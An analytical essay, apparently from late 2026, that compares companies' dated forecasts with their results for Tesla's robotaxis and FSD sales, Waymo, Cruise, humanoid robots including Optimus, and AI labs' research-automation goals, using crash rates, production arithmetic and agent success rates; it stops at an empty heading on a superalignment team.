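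Tesla's 24 crashes in nearly two million miles work out to about one every 80,000 miles, while Electrek puts Waymo's rate at one every 98,600. Tesla has had so few crashes that, allowing for chance, its true rate could be anywhere from one in 56,000 miles to one in 130,000, so these counts don't show that its cars crash more often than Waymo's. They also don't show that either company's cars are worse than human drivers, because robotaxi companies have to report small bumps that most people never would. NHTSA relaxed the reporting rules for minor crashes in June 2025, which makes Waymo's older record look slightly worse by comparison.

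Motorhead also found that in five of Tesla's crashes, three of them since January 2026, someone was driving the car remotely, usually because it had stopped and could not go on. A person has therefore driven part of the way on some Tesla trips with nobody in the driver's seat. None of more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, describes someone driving remotely at the time of a crash. Tesla's Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). NHTSA has sent Tesla 21 questions about how it certified the car, which lacks the usual controls.

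### Customers who paid in advance

Tesla began selling Full Self-Driving in 2016, years before it had developed anything like that capability. Buyers paid for the finished feature and received parts of it as Tesla completed them.

| From | US price | What a buyer could use at the time |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | $3,000, plus $5,000 for the required Enhanced Autopilot | Nothing from the $3,000 package |
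| April 2019 | $5,000 | Lane changes and exits on motorways, parking, summoning the car in a car park |
| October 2020 | $10,000 | The same, plus stopping at traffic lights; a few testers had city driving |
| September 2022 | $15,000 | Supervised city driving for testers, and for all North American buyers from November |
| April 2024 | $8,000, or $99 a month | Supervised driving on most roads |
| February 2026 | Monthly subscription only | Supervised driving from door to door |

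Each payment worked like an interest-free loan with no repayment date. Tesla could spend the cash immediately, though accounting rules required it to defer part of the revenue until it delivered more of the feature. When it opened city driving to all North American buyers in late 2022, it recognized $324 million of this deferred revenue in one quarter.

Musk encouraged people to buy early, saying the price would rise as the software improved. The price did rise until 2022, so someone who paid $5,000 in 2019 and kept the car got a product that Tesla later sold for $15,000. Buyers who paid that peak price did badly. A customer who subscribed in September 2022 instead would have paid $199 a month at first and $99 from April 2024. At that rate, the payments would not add up to $15,000 until 2033.

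Early buyers of Tesla's Full Self-Driving package took some of the same risk as shareholders but had no share in the gains. In October 2016, the package's $3,000 price would have bought Tesla stock worth about $85,000 ten years later. Few people could have known that, and most customers bought the package to use it. But those who bought it in 2016 and sold the car four years later would have had very little use from it, because the feature normally stayed with the car.

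Tesla's largest unmet obligation is to owners of cars with older computers. It had told buyers that their cars had all the hardware they needed, but it later replaced the computers in many of the 2016 to 2019 cars, free of charge, with one called Hardware 3. Tesla later conceded that Hardware 3 could not support unsupervised driving either. In January 2025 Musk said Tesla would have to upgrade that computer for everyone who had bought FSD, and that he was glad not many people had. In mid-2026 these owners began to receive "v14 lite", a reduced version of the current supervised software. Lambert reported that Tesla skipped a question on its October 2026 results call about when these owners would get a free upgrade, although shareholders had voted it the fifth most important. Tesla had still not given the owners a plan.

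Paid FSD users made up about 12% of the fleet in October 2025, according to Webull's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). A year later Tesla counted 1.74 million subscriptions, 67% more, a figure that includes people who paid upfront. Many customers evidently think supervised driving is worth the money. Like the Falcon 9, it is an intermediate product, and monthly subscriptions let Tesla charge for what the car can do now. If unsupervised driving is delayed again, monthly subscribers can cancel, unlike the customers who paid $15,000 upfront.

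### Waymo's forecasts and its record

Waymo began in 2009 as a project inside Google, and its early forecasts were also too optimistic. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to experience its cars within five years. A few hundred people in Phoenix did get rides in 2017, with a safety driver at the wheel. In early 2018 the company said it would open a driverless service to the public that year. It opened a service in December, so for a while Waymo too could point to an on-time launch, but the cars still had safety drivers. Waymo did not offer driverless rides to the general public until October 2020, about 21 months late, a relative slip of more than 2.

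Waymo fell further short on scale. In 2018 it said it would put up to 20,000 Jaguar cars into service within about two years of the start of production in 2020, enough for a million trips a day. In mid-2026 it had nearly 3,900 vehicles and gave more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to EVwire. That is about 71,000 a day, or 7% of the 2018 figure.

Waymo is still by far the largest driverless service in the United States. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars averaged 3.9 million miles a week without a driver in the second quarter of 2026, seven times Tesla's total in its best week, and have covered 271.3 million since 2020. Fortune (2026) reported that in February Waymo was operating in six metropolitan areas and planned to launch in 20 more cities during 2026. Waymo also aims for a million paid rides a week by the end of the year,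 which would mean doubling its mid-year figure in six months.

Waymo has the better safety evidence, mainly because it has driven so much further. Its own researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. A newer study, covered in *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities* (Archer, 2026), also found robotaxis safer than human drivers, with the widest gap in Phoenix. But according to Fortune, David Zipper of MIT wrote in Bloomberg that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. Deaths are too rare to settle the question. At the American average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had around three over the total distance Waymo has driven.

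The cars also make mistakes that few people would. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. That same month, a power cut in San Francisco left many Waymo cars stopped in the road.

### Cruise

General Motors bought Cruise, a San Francisco start-up, in 2016. The next year it told investors that Cruise would launch a driverless taxi service in a big city in 2019. That year it postponed the launch without giving a new date. GM later forecast that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030. Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022, about two and a half years late.

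By the autumn of 2023 Cruise's cars had driven about five million miles without a driver. Tesla probably did not pass that driverless distance until November 2026. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car ran her over, stopped, and then pulled towards the kerb, dragging her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, partly because the company had not been open about the dragging. In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's taxi service, after spending more than $10 billion, and moved the engineers to work on driver assistance for its own cars.

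Cruise therefore met its first target late and abandoned the larger one. Its technology worked well enough for a paid service, but its handling of one crash damaged the company as much as the crash itself. This makes Musk's worry about injuring even one person seem reasonable.

### What the comparison can show

All three companies badly underestimated the time they needed, allowing one to five years in their early forecasts. Waymo took more than eleven years from the start of its project to open driverless rides to the general public, Tesla more than nine from its 2016 announcement, and Cruise about eight from its founding. The companies used different equipment and had different leaders, so the problem itself was probably harder than the people working on it expected.

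The comparison provides much less evidence about whose method is better. Waymo's cars carry lidar, which measures distance with lasers, as well as radar, cameras and detailed maps. Tesla relies on cameras, and Elluswamy argues that its robotaxis have proved wrong the experts who said this approach could not be safe, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. But 380,000 miles is too short a distance to establish much about injuries. Tesla has shown that cameras can support a driverless service in six metropolitan areas. If cameras prove safe enough at Waymo's scale, Tesla will have a large advantage, because it already builds cars by the million and its sensors are cheap.

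Tesla's driverless service has also grown faster from its start than Waymo's did. It passed a million driverless miles within about eight months, while Waymo needed more than two years. But Tesla started five years later, with better chips and AI methods, and billions of miles of supervised driving by customers to learn from. Its fleet is also concentrated in Texas and Florida, where the rules are looser.

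The companies also differed in funding. Alphabet could pay for Waymo out of its advertising profits for a decade and did not need the public to believe in a launch date. Tesla sold the feature to car buyers, and promising it soon made it easier to sell. That gave Tesla a motive for optimistic forecasts, but GM and Google also made them without selling a self-driving package. Comparing three companies also cannot establish whether bold dates sped up the work, since nobody knows how fast Tesla would have progressed without them.

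Austin offers a fairer test of the cars themselves because both companies now drive similar distances there, in the same weather and under the same state law. In mid-October Tesla drove 438,000 driverless miles in the city in a week, compared with a weekly average of 406,000 for Waymo in the spring. Musk said the race "was never a real contest", but he was comparing Tesla's best week with a four-month-old figure for Waymo. If both companies publish every crash with a full description and disclose when a remote operator was driving, a year or two of that data could show whether Tesla's cheaper sensors make its cars less safe.

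## Humanoid robots: production targets and working machines

Tesla plans to reuse the AI methods behind its driving software in Optimus, an adult-sized humanoid robot it announced in August 2021. In September 2025 Musk predicted that Optimus would eventually make up 80% of Tesla's value, according to Axios' *Musk* (2025). On 3 December 2026 he told shareholders that it would also make up 80% of revenue in the long term, according to 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026). If Tesla has kept up the production rate that journalists reported for August 2026, it has built several thousand robots. It expects to deliver the first one to an outside customer around the end of 2027.

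### What a robot count leaves out

Musk's goal is a robot that can do useful work, and a company can build many robots without getting much closer to that goal. Suppose one company has 1,000 robots that each do an hour of useful work a day before they need help, and another has 100 that each do 16 hours. The smaller fleet does 60% more work. 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, argues that it is becoming easy to count the robots a company makes but will be harder to tell how much value each one creates, and that the two do not yet reliably rise together.

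A company that talks about its robots may mean any of these:

- A staged or remotely operated demonstration. The robot repeats movements that engineers programmed in advance, or a person elsewhere steers it. This can show that the body works, but it is poor evidence about the software.
- A robot built. It has left the production line, perhaps for a storeroom.
- A robot collecting training data. It practises tasks, or a person guides it through them, and engineers use the recordings to improve the software. Nobody may need the work it does.
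- A robot doing paid work. It does a job that someone would otherwise pay a person or another machine to do, possibly in its maker's own factory.
- A robot sold to an outside customer. A buyer has decided that it is worth the price, though perhaps for research or display.

Tesla's demonstrations have often left viewers unsure whether its robots were acting on their own. At the 2021 announcement, a dancer performed in what was obviously a robot costume. In January 2024 Musk posted a video of Optimus folding a shirt. After viewers spotted an operator's hand at the edge of the picture, he acknowledged that the robot could not yet do this on its own. That October, remote operators helped robots serve drinks and chat to guests at a Tesla event. Fortune (2025) reported that an Optimus handing out water bottles in Miami in December 2025 raised both hands towards its head and fell over backwards.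 Many viewers thought it was copying an operator taking off a headset.

Musk makes the same complaint about his competitors. In July 2026 he told investors that the impressive robot demonstrations on the internet were "pre-programmed or remote controlled", according to AllMind. That was probably true of many of them, and it was also true of several of Tesla's. Some companies are open about using remote control. When 1X began taking orders in October 2025 for Neo, a $20,000 household robot, it said its staff would steer the robot remotely through chores it had not learned.

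In November 2025 the Chinese car maker XPeng showed a humanoid robot that walked so smoothly that some people thought there was a person inside. XPeng's staff proved it was a machine by cutting open the covering on its leg, but that did not show whether the robot could do a job.

In October 2026 Musk promised to release a video within a month or two showing Optimus doing tasks that nobody had programmed. Such a video would be better evidence of the robot's abilities than one of it dancing. But companies choose which attempts to publish, so viewers would need to know how many attempts failed.

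### Tesla's targets and output

In April 2022, Musk hoped to have a first version of Tesla's humanoid robot in production in 2023. In September 2022, a prototype walked on stage without support, and he expected Tesla to be ready to take orders in three to five years, between 2025 and 2027.

In April 2024, Elon Musk said that Optimus would be working in Tesla's factories by the end of the year and that deliveries to other companies would begin in 2025. According to Morris (2024), he postponed both dates three months later, saying that Tesla would make a small number of "genuinely useful" robots for itself in 2025 and, "hopefully", a large number for other companies in 2026.

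In January 2025 Musk told investors that Tesla's internal plan was to build roughly 10,000 robots that year. He thought it would probably fall short, but he expected several thousand and was confident they would be doing useful things by December. According to Longport, Tesla also had targets of 5,000 robots for 2025 and 50,000 for 2026. By October it had reportedly dropped the 5,000 target, and press reports put the number it had built in the hundreds.

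Electrek's *Tesla pushes Optimus V3 reveal later this year* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Musk admitted that no Optimus was doing useful work in Tesla's factories. His wording at the time was a little milder. He said that the robots had done some basic tasks but that Tesla was not using them in any material way. Fortune (2026) reports that he warned the same month that early production would be "agonizingly slow".

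| Announced | Target | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | First version in production | 2023 | Missed; Tesla announced the start of production in October 2026 |
| April 2024 | Robots at work in Tesla's factories | End of 2024 | Missed; by September 2026 some did set tasks under supervision |
| April 2024 | Deliveries to other companies | 2025 | Missed; now expected around the end of 2027 |
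| January 2025 | About 10,000 robots built | End of 2025 | Missed; a few hundred, according to press reports |
| 2025 | 50,000 robots built in a year | End of 2026 | Out of reach |
| January 2026 | Sales to the public | End of 2027 | Open, but industrial companies now come first |
| April 2026 | Production starts at Fremont, California | Late July or August 2026 | On time or up to two months late, depending on what counts as production |
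| October 2026 | 20,000 robots a week | Late 2027 at the earliest | Open |

Deliveries to other companies have slipped by two years. Musk's April 2024 forecast allowed up to 20 months, so the relative slip is 1.2. He allowed eight months for factory work. If the supervised tasks count, Tesla met that target about 21 months late, a relative slip of 2.6. If "working" means doing a job that a person no longer has to do, Tesla has not yet shown that it has met the target.

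Tesla's output of Optimus robots rose roughly tenfold within a few months in 2026, according to The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins*. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla made a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter and several hundred a week in August, and aimed to make more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year. But Tesla kept most of them for testing, training and data collection. The few in its factories worked in closely supervised areas on specific tasks that engineers had programmed. Tesla intends to sell a different version, which must first pass stricter durability tests.

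On 21 October Tesla announced that production of its Optimus robots had begun on its high-volume line at Fremont, where it used to build the Model S and Model X. It called the robots the first it had made to production quality. 易 notes that the company disclosed no output, orders or revenue for them. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that Tesla has installed most of a line for a million robots a year, but that Musk expects it to take at least another year to reach full speed, about 20,000 a week. For comparison, Tesla delivered about 37,000 cars a week in the third quarter.

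Musk repeated the main dates at the shareholders' meeting on 3 December. He expected production at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027 and deliveries outside the company around the end of that year. The first of these would be for industrial jobs that are dangerous, repetitive or must be done around the clock. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) observes that nearly everything he announced there was a target rather than a delivery.

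The end-of-2027 date has lasted longer than the April 2024 forecasts, which Musk replaced within three months. New Market Pitch's *Tesla Optimus Deployment Tracker (2026)* (2026) records that he gave the 2027 date in January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. In April 2026 he was aiming for Optimus to be useful outside Tesla "sometime next year", according to TechRepublic's *Tesla Optimus Robot Launch Timeline Targets 2027 Scale* (2026). The customers have changed, though. At Davos he was talking about selling to consumers, whose homes are much harder places for a robot to work than a factory with trained staff and fixed routines.

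### Why the slowest part sets the pace

Optimus has about 10,000 different parts, and in April 2026 none of them had been through mass production, according to Electrek. Musk told investors that output would move only as fast as the "least lucky, slowest, dumbest part" among them. The arithmetic is simple. If each robot needs *n* of a certain part, and suppliers can provide *s* of that part a week, then:

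weekly output = the smallest value of *s* / *n* across all the parts

Harmonic reducers show how tight this limit can be. These are compact gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement a joint needs. On 3 December Musk said that a million robots would need 14 million of them, six times current world production, according to 量子位's *特斯拉机器人明年交付，目标年产百万台！* (2026). That puts world production at about 2.3 million a year. Even if Tesla bought every one and had enough of every other part, it could complete only about 167,000 robots a year, or 3,200 a week, about a sixth of its target.

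In 2025 Tesla could not make enough working hands for its humanoid robots, and it reportedly stockpiled bodies without them. Making the other parts faster would only have added to the stockpile. Quartz describes the difficulty of giving the hands human-like dexterity as one of the main obstacles that year.

Faulty parts cause a related problem. Suppose, as an invented example, that every one of the 10,000 parts is present and sound in 9,999 robots out of 10,000. If the faults are independent, the chance that a given robot has no faulty or missing parts is:

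0.9999^10,000 ≈ 37%

Nearly two-thirds of the robots would need more work, even though each supplier's record looks excellent. Real suppliers probably do worse at first. The problems Lambert lists for Optimus include parts that did not line up during assembly and suppliers who could not maintain quality at higher volumes.

Car makers avoid much of this because they can buy wheels, mirrors and windscreens from companies that already make them by the million. Musk said in July that Tesla had to create the supply chain for Optimus or make the parts itself. He expects production to follow an S-curve, with a long, flat start, then a steep rise and a levelling off. The start lasts longer if the design keeps changing, because a new finger joint, for example, may need new tools at the supplier and new machines on the assembly line.

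### Hands, durability and general-purpose control

The hands cause the most trouble. According to New Market Pitch, each has 22 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving, and the pair uses 50 actuators, the small motor units that move them. Small motors are weak, so they need gears to give the fingers a useful grip, and the gears have tiny teeth that carry heavy loads. On the October results call, a Tesla engineer listed the custom gears among the parts whose reliability was still a concern. The fingers must also be soft enough to hold delicate objects but tough enough to survive constant rubbing, since a robot's skin, as Musk pointed out, does not repair itself the way human skin does.

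A robot with many actuators is harder to make durable. If each of the 50 actuators had a 1% chance of failing in a given month, the chance of at least one failure would be about 39%. Not every failure would stop the robot, but one that left it unable to close its thumb would make it much less useful for assembly work.

Hands that Tesla used to train robots in parcel sorting lasted about six weeks and cost more than $6,000 each, according to Particle News's summary of a 2025 report by the Chinese outlet LatePost. At that rate, a two-handed robot would need about 17 new hands a year, costing more than $100,000, which is well over twice what an American warehouse worker typically earns. The figures come from one anonymous source in Tesla's supply chain and concern an older design, and the price should fall with volume. But XPeng's chief executive, He Xiaopeng, said in November 2025 that hands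 had lasted about a month in factory trials.

The rest of the robot must also be durable. A broken-down wheeled machine can often be pushed aside, but Musk told investors that when a 70-kilogram Optimus fails, someone has to "carry it out like a body". In October he said Tesla still had to make sure the robot did not wear out after a month of use.

The software for general-purpose control may take longest to develop. Musk uses the term to mean that a person can ask Optimus to do something, or show it a video, and it will do the task without any programming. He acknowledged in July that no one had achieved this. An industrial robot can repeat one weld for years because the car body always arrives in the same place, but a general-purpose robot must cope with a part that is upside down, a box that has split or a tool that someone has moved.

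Tesla also has less data for Optimus than it had for driving, because customers' cars supply millions of examples and there is no comparable fleet of robots. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, told investors that Optimus would learn from watching factory workers, from demonstrations by a dedicated team and from internet videos. Large numbers of robots would then practise tasks in what Tesla calls the Optimus Academy, learning from their successes and failures.

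Musk wants 10,000 to 20,000 robots for the academy, according to *Musk says training Tesla's Optimus robots is like raising a toddler* (Stanciuc, 2026). At 500 a week, building them would take 20 to 40 weeks. Tesla could therefore report high production figures for much of 2027 while sending every new robot to the academy.

Tesla's car business is paying for the development of Optimus, its humanoid robot. In the third quarter of 2026, Tesla's spending on research and development rose by 69% and its operating profit fell by 56%, according to 易. Optimus has not yet led to an intermediate product that Tesla can sell, as SpaceX did with the Falcon 9 and Tesla did with supervised driving software.

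Mistakes should be less of a problem for Optimus than for a robotaxi. A robot that drops a part can often pick it up and try again, while a bad mistake by a robotaxi can kill someone. Optimus could therefore be worth using in a fenced-off area of a factory with an error rate that would be too high for a robotaxi.

### What other makers have delivered

| Maker and robot | Announced | Shipped or put to work | Who paid |
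|---|---|---|---|
| Agility Robotics, Digit | In 2023, a factory able to make 10,000 robots a year | Moving boxes at a warehouse in Georgia since 2024; also at a Toyota plant in Ontario | The logistics company GXO, and Toyota |
| Figure, Figure 02 | In 2025, a path to 100,000 robots within four years | A pilot at a BMW plant in South Carolina | BMW, an undisclosed amount |
| Boston Dynamics, Atlas | A factory able to make 30,000 robots a year | First robots due to go to Hyundai in 2026 | Hyundai, which controls Boston Dynamics |
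| Unitree, several models | Mass production of the low-cost R1 | More than 5,500 humanoids in 2025 | Mostly universities and laboratories |
| Tesla, Optimus | 10,000 robots in 2025 | Several hundred a week in August 2026, for Tesla's own use | No outside customer |

Agility has some of the clearest evidence of paid work. In June 2024 GXO announced that it would pay for Digit as a service over several years instead of buying the robots. Digit's job is narrow. It lifts plastic boxes onto a conveyor. By November 2025 it had moved 100,000 of them at the Georgia site, according to Agility. That is fewer than 300 per working day, which one person could probably move in a few hours. These deployments would use only a tiny part of the stated capacity of the factory Agility announced in 2023.

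BMW has published its own figures for a pilot of Figure's robot. Over about ten months in 2025, the robot placed more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding and helped to build more than 30,000 cars. It ran for about 1,250 hours, so it placed roughly 72 parts an hour. A full-time employee would work about 1,700 hours in the same period, so the robot did around three-quarters of one person's hours. Electrek says investors have valued Figure at $39 billion, which is clearly based on what the company might do later.

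Boston Dynamics has decades of experience with walking machines, and Electrek reported in April 2026 that the company was shipping Atlas to the factories of Hyundai, its parent company, that year. A sale to a parent company is weaker evidence that the robots are useful than a sale to an unrelated customer, because Hyundai gains from Boston Dynamics' success even if the robots are not yet worth their price. Hyundai has also been fairly cautious about what Atlas will do. In January 2026, it planned for Atlas to start sorting parts at its Georgia car plant in 2028 and move on to assembly by 2030.

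Unitree, a Chinese company, has sold far more humanoids than the others in the table. Its 2026 share prospectus shows that nearly three-quarters of its humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025 came from research and education. These customers wanted robots to study, so Unitree could sell to them without first solving the problems of hands or general-purpose control. At 500 a week, Tesla would need only 11 weeks to build as many humanoids as Unitree shipped in 2025, though it would not have sold any of them.

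Musk told shareholders in December that Tesla had no direct competitor able to make humanoids at scale, apart from some promising outside supply chains. Lambert disagrees and thinks XPeng and Boston Dynamics look at least as far along. They may be judging progress differently. Few companies have built a line as large as the one at Fremont, so Tesla could be ahead in manufacturing while Agility and Figure are ahead in work for outside customers. XPeng has responded to the problem with hands by choosing jobs that require little gripping. He Xiaopeng said its robots would start as guides and sales assistants.

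### A normal start or an impossible target

Tesla's history supports the view that slow early output is normal. In July 2017 Musk expected Tesla to build 20,000 Model 3 cars that December, but it built only about 2,400 in the entire fourth quarter. It reached 5,000 a week at the end of June 2018, about six months behind schedule, and the Model 3 became one of the best-selling electric cars in the world. Output in the first two quarters was therefore a very poor guide to the car's later success. The tenfold rise in Optimus output during 2026 could be the start of a similar increase, although Optimus is harder to start producing because so many of its parts are new.

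The comparison with the Model 3 works only for manufacturing. The car could do its job when it left the factory, and buyers were already waiting for it. An S-curve in production can explain why Tesla built hundreds of robots in 2025 instead of thousands, but not why those robots had no useful work to do. Musk had also forecast that they would do useful work, and he was more confident about that than about how many Tesla would build.

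The 2025 targets also assumed that Tesla had a finished robot to manufacture, but it was still redesigning the hand, and almost two years later it is still changing parts of the design. Musk had been through the Model 3's difficulties, so he had good reason in January 2025 to expect the long, slow start to production he described to investors 18 months later. He fairly warned that Tesla would probably fall short of 10,000 robots, but "several thousand" was also far too high. This doesn't prove that he disbelieved the forecast, but it suggests that outsiders could reasonably have rejected it at the time by asking whether anyone had seen an Optimus work a full shift.

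Musk's 2026 forecasts were better in some respects. In April he refused to give a production figure for the year. *Elon Musk Strikes Unusually Cautious Tone on Tesla Call* (Wayt) reports that Musk wanted to "inject some reality into the situation" when an investor call turned to the start of Optimus production. In October he named the problems Tesla had to solve before it could sell the robot. However, meeting the date still depends on solving the problems with the robot's hands, durability and AI within about a year, and the hands have been holding up production since 2025.

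A first delivery by the end of 2027 is plausible, partly because Tesla could meet the wording of the promise by supplying ten robots to one friendly company, or even to SpaceX. Reaching 20,000 a week by then looks much less likely, since it would require a 40-fold increase from 500 a week while the design is still changing.

Tesla can find out whether Optimus is useful without waiting for an outside buyer. It employs more than 100,000 people, many of them in the repetitive factory jobs it wants the robot to do, and it would save money as soon as Optimus could do any of those jobs more cheaply. If Tesla published how many hours its robots work in its own plants each week, and how often someone has to step in, investors could judge its progress far better than they can from the number of robots built at Fremont.

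## AI laboratories and their dated research goals

OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it aimed to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026 it said it had met the first target. Companies working on spaceflight, driverless cars and humanoid robots have met few of their dated targets on time. AI models have also improved faster than many outside forecasters expected, so of these fields, AI research least fits the pattern of bold dates and long delays.

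Part of the difference is that an AI laboratory can test new software within hours and give it to its staff the same day, without waiting for a launch window or a parts supplier. AI companies' record on promises about safety research and data centres is more like that of other technology companies.

### The automated research intern

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave both dates on a livestream, The Information reported. Sam Altman, the chief executive, added that the company might "totally fail". "Research intern" was a vague standard, since interns' work ranges from running experiments to tidying spreadsheets. By March 2026 OpenAI had made it more specific. Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, described a system that could handle tasks that would take a person a few days. Six months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration*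 (2026) declared the goal met. It kept the same task length and added that the tasks would be well defined and that people would direct the work.

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI itself chose the target, decided what would count as meeting it and measured the result. The few-days standard was at least public before the results. A bigger weakness is that the definition doesn't specify how many of these tasks the intern must complete or how much help a researcher may give it.

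Much of OpenAI's evidence in September was about how heavily its researchers used agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and agents put in 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Researchers also ran more experiments, but they had much more computing power. OpenAI cautioned that research as a whole would probably not speed up in proportion to these figures.

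Success rates on real tasks are better evidence. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had done what researchers asked, and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Over the six months to July, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

In November OpenAI published a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). For tasks of two to four hours, agents succeeded without help an estimated 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they handed over, so the rise doesn't measure ability alone.

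A success rate below half can still save a lot of time. Suppose that a task would take a researcher three hours, that she needs half an hour to instruct the agent and check its work, and that she does the task herself if it fails. Her average time per task is then:

- at 23% success: 0.5 + 0.77 × 3 = 2.81 hours, a saving of 6%
- at 46% success: 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.12 hours, a saving of 29%

Doubling the success rate more than quadruples the saving. This assumes she can spot a failure within the half hour, which is harder when an experiment has a subtle error than when a program crashes.

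These rates do not settle whether OpenAI met its target, because they cover tasks of up to one working day and the definition mentions a few days. But the definition allows human direction, so an agent can satisfy it and still need help. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI delivered the intern on time by its own definition, though someone who expected it to finish several days' work alone, most of the time, would probably call it late.

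### The researcher due in March 2028

OpenAI wants the 2028 system to advance deep learning (the method behind today's AI models) and alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend). It would work under human supervision. Pachocki himself imagines something more ambitious, which Heaven reports as "a whole research lab in a data center".

Higher success rates on assigned tasks may not be enough for OpenAI to meet its goal, because a good researcher also decides which questions are worth asking. As of August 2026, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents produced, and people still set the research priorities. But the unaided success rate for the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months, and OpenAI has until March 2028 to improve it further. The result would be easier to judge if OpenAI published a set of research problems and a pass mark well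 before the deadline and let outsiders grade the work.

OpenAI might also miss its March 2028 goal deliberately. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that when the company announced its progress, Pachocki called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop development if it finds the risk unacceptable, so a delay for that reason would honor this promise even though it broke the one about the date. But OpenAI could also cite safety to excuse a technical failure, so outsiders would need to see the evidence.

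### Forecasts by AI leaders

Leaders of AI companies also make forecasts about the whole field. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* collects several by Altman, Musk (whose AI company, xAI, is now part of SpaceX) and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (2026) discusses Amodei's forecast about jobs. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) includes a forecast about scientific discoveries.

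| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, December 2024 | "Increasingly likely" that AI will exceed the intelligence of any single human | End of 2025 | Missed; in January 2026 he moved it to the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest |
| Amodei, January 2025 | AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" | 2026 or 2027 | Open |
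| Altman, January 2025 | Artificial general intelligence will "probably get developed" during Trump's term | January 2029 | Open, and hard to check without an agreed definition |
| Amodei, March 2025 | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | June to September 2025 | True at Anthropic by October 2025, according to Amodei; late for the industry |
| Amodei, May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% | 2030 | Open |
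| OpenAI, November 2025 | AI capable of making "very small discoveries" | 2026 | Exceeded |

Amodei did not specify whose code his forecast covered. In October 2025 he defended it by pointing to Anthropic and some of the companies it worked with. Most listeners had heard a broader claim in March, when he was talking about AI's effect on programmers in general. That autumn, even Google, a heavy user of AI, said that AI generated about half of its code. The forecast was therefore roughly right about one of the most advanced companies and too early for everyone else.

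AI writing 90% of code is also a smaller change than it sounds if the total amount of code grows. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in 2026 its engineers shipped on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If people had written all the earlier code and AI wrote 90% of the new code, each engineer would still write 80% as much by hand as before. If AI wrote 99%, that would fall to 8%, so the last few percentage points would affect programmers more than the first ninety.

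OpenAI's forecast about discoveries, by contrast, was too cautious, even though the company had commercial reasons to exaggerate. It expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. In September 2026 it published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each. OpenAI has also reported advances on long-standing problems in geometry, cryptography and complexity theory.

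Musk's forecasts of general AI look more like his dates for Mars. In April 2024 he expected AI smarter than the smartest human "probably next year", and in January 2026 he still expected it within one or two years. His wording also makes the forecast hard to judge, because AI models are already far better than any person at some tasks and worse than most people at others.

Some forecasts sound nearer than they are because people repeat only the earliest date. According to cpwalker's *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, in February 2026 Amodei was 90% confident of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, meaning AI systems that could do research at the level of Nobel laureates across many fields. That is compatible with his earlier mentions of 2026 or 2027, since someone can think 2027 likely and still leave a 10% chance that it takes more than ten years. But an investor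 who plans around 2027 takes far more risk than one who plans around 2036.

AI can do part of a job without replacing the person who does it. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* criticises job forecasts that ignore this distinction, and cites a mistake by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Hospitals kept hiring radiologists, who also advise other doctors, perform procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis. Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs could fail in the same way even if his forecasts about what AI can do come true.

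### The superalignment team

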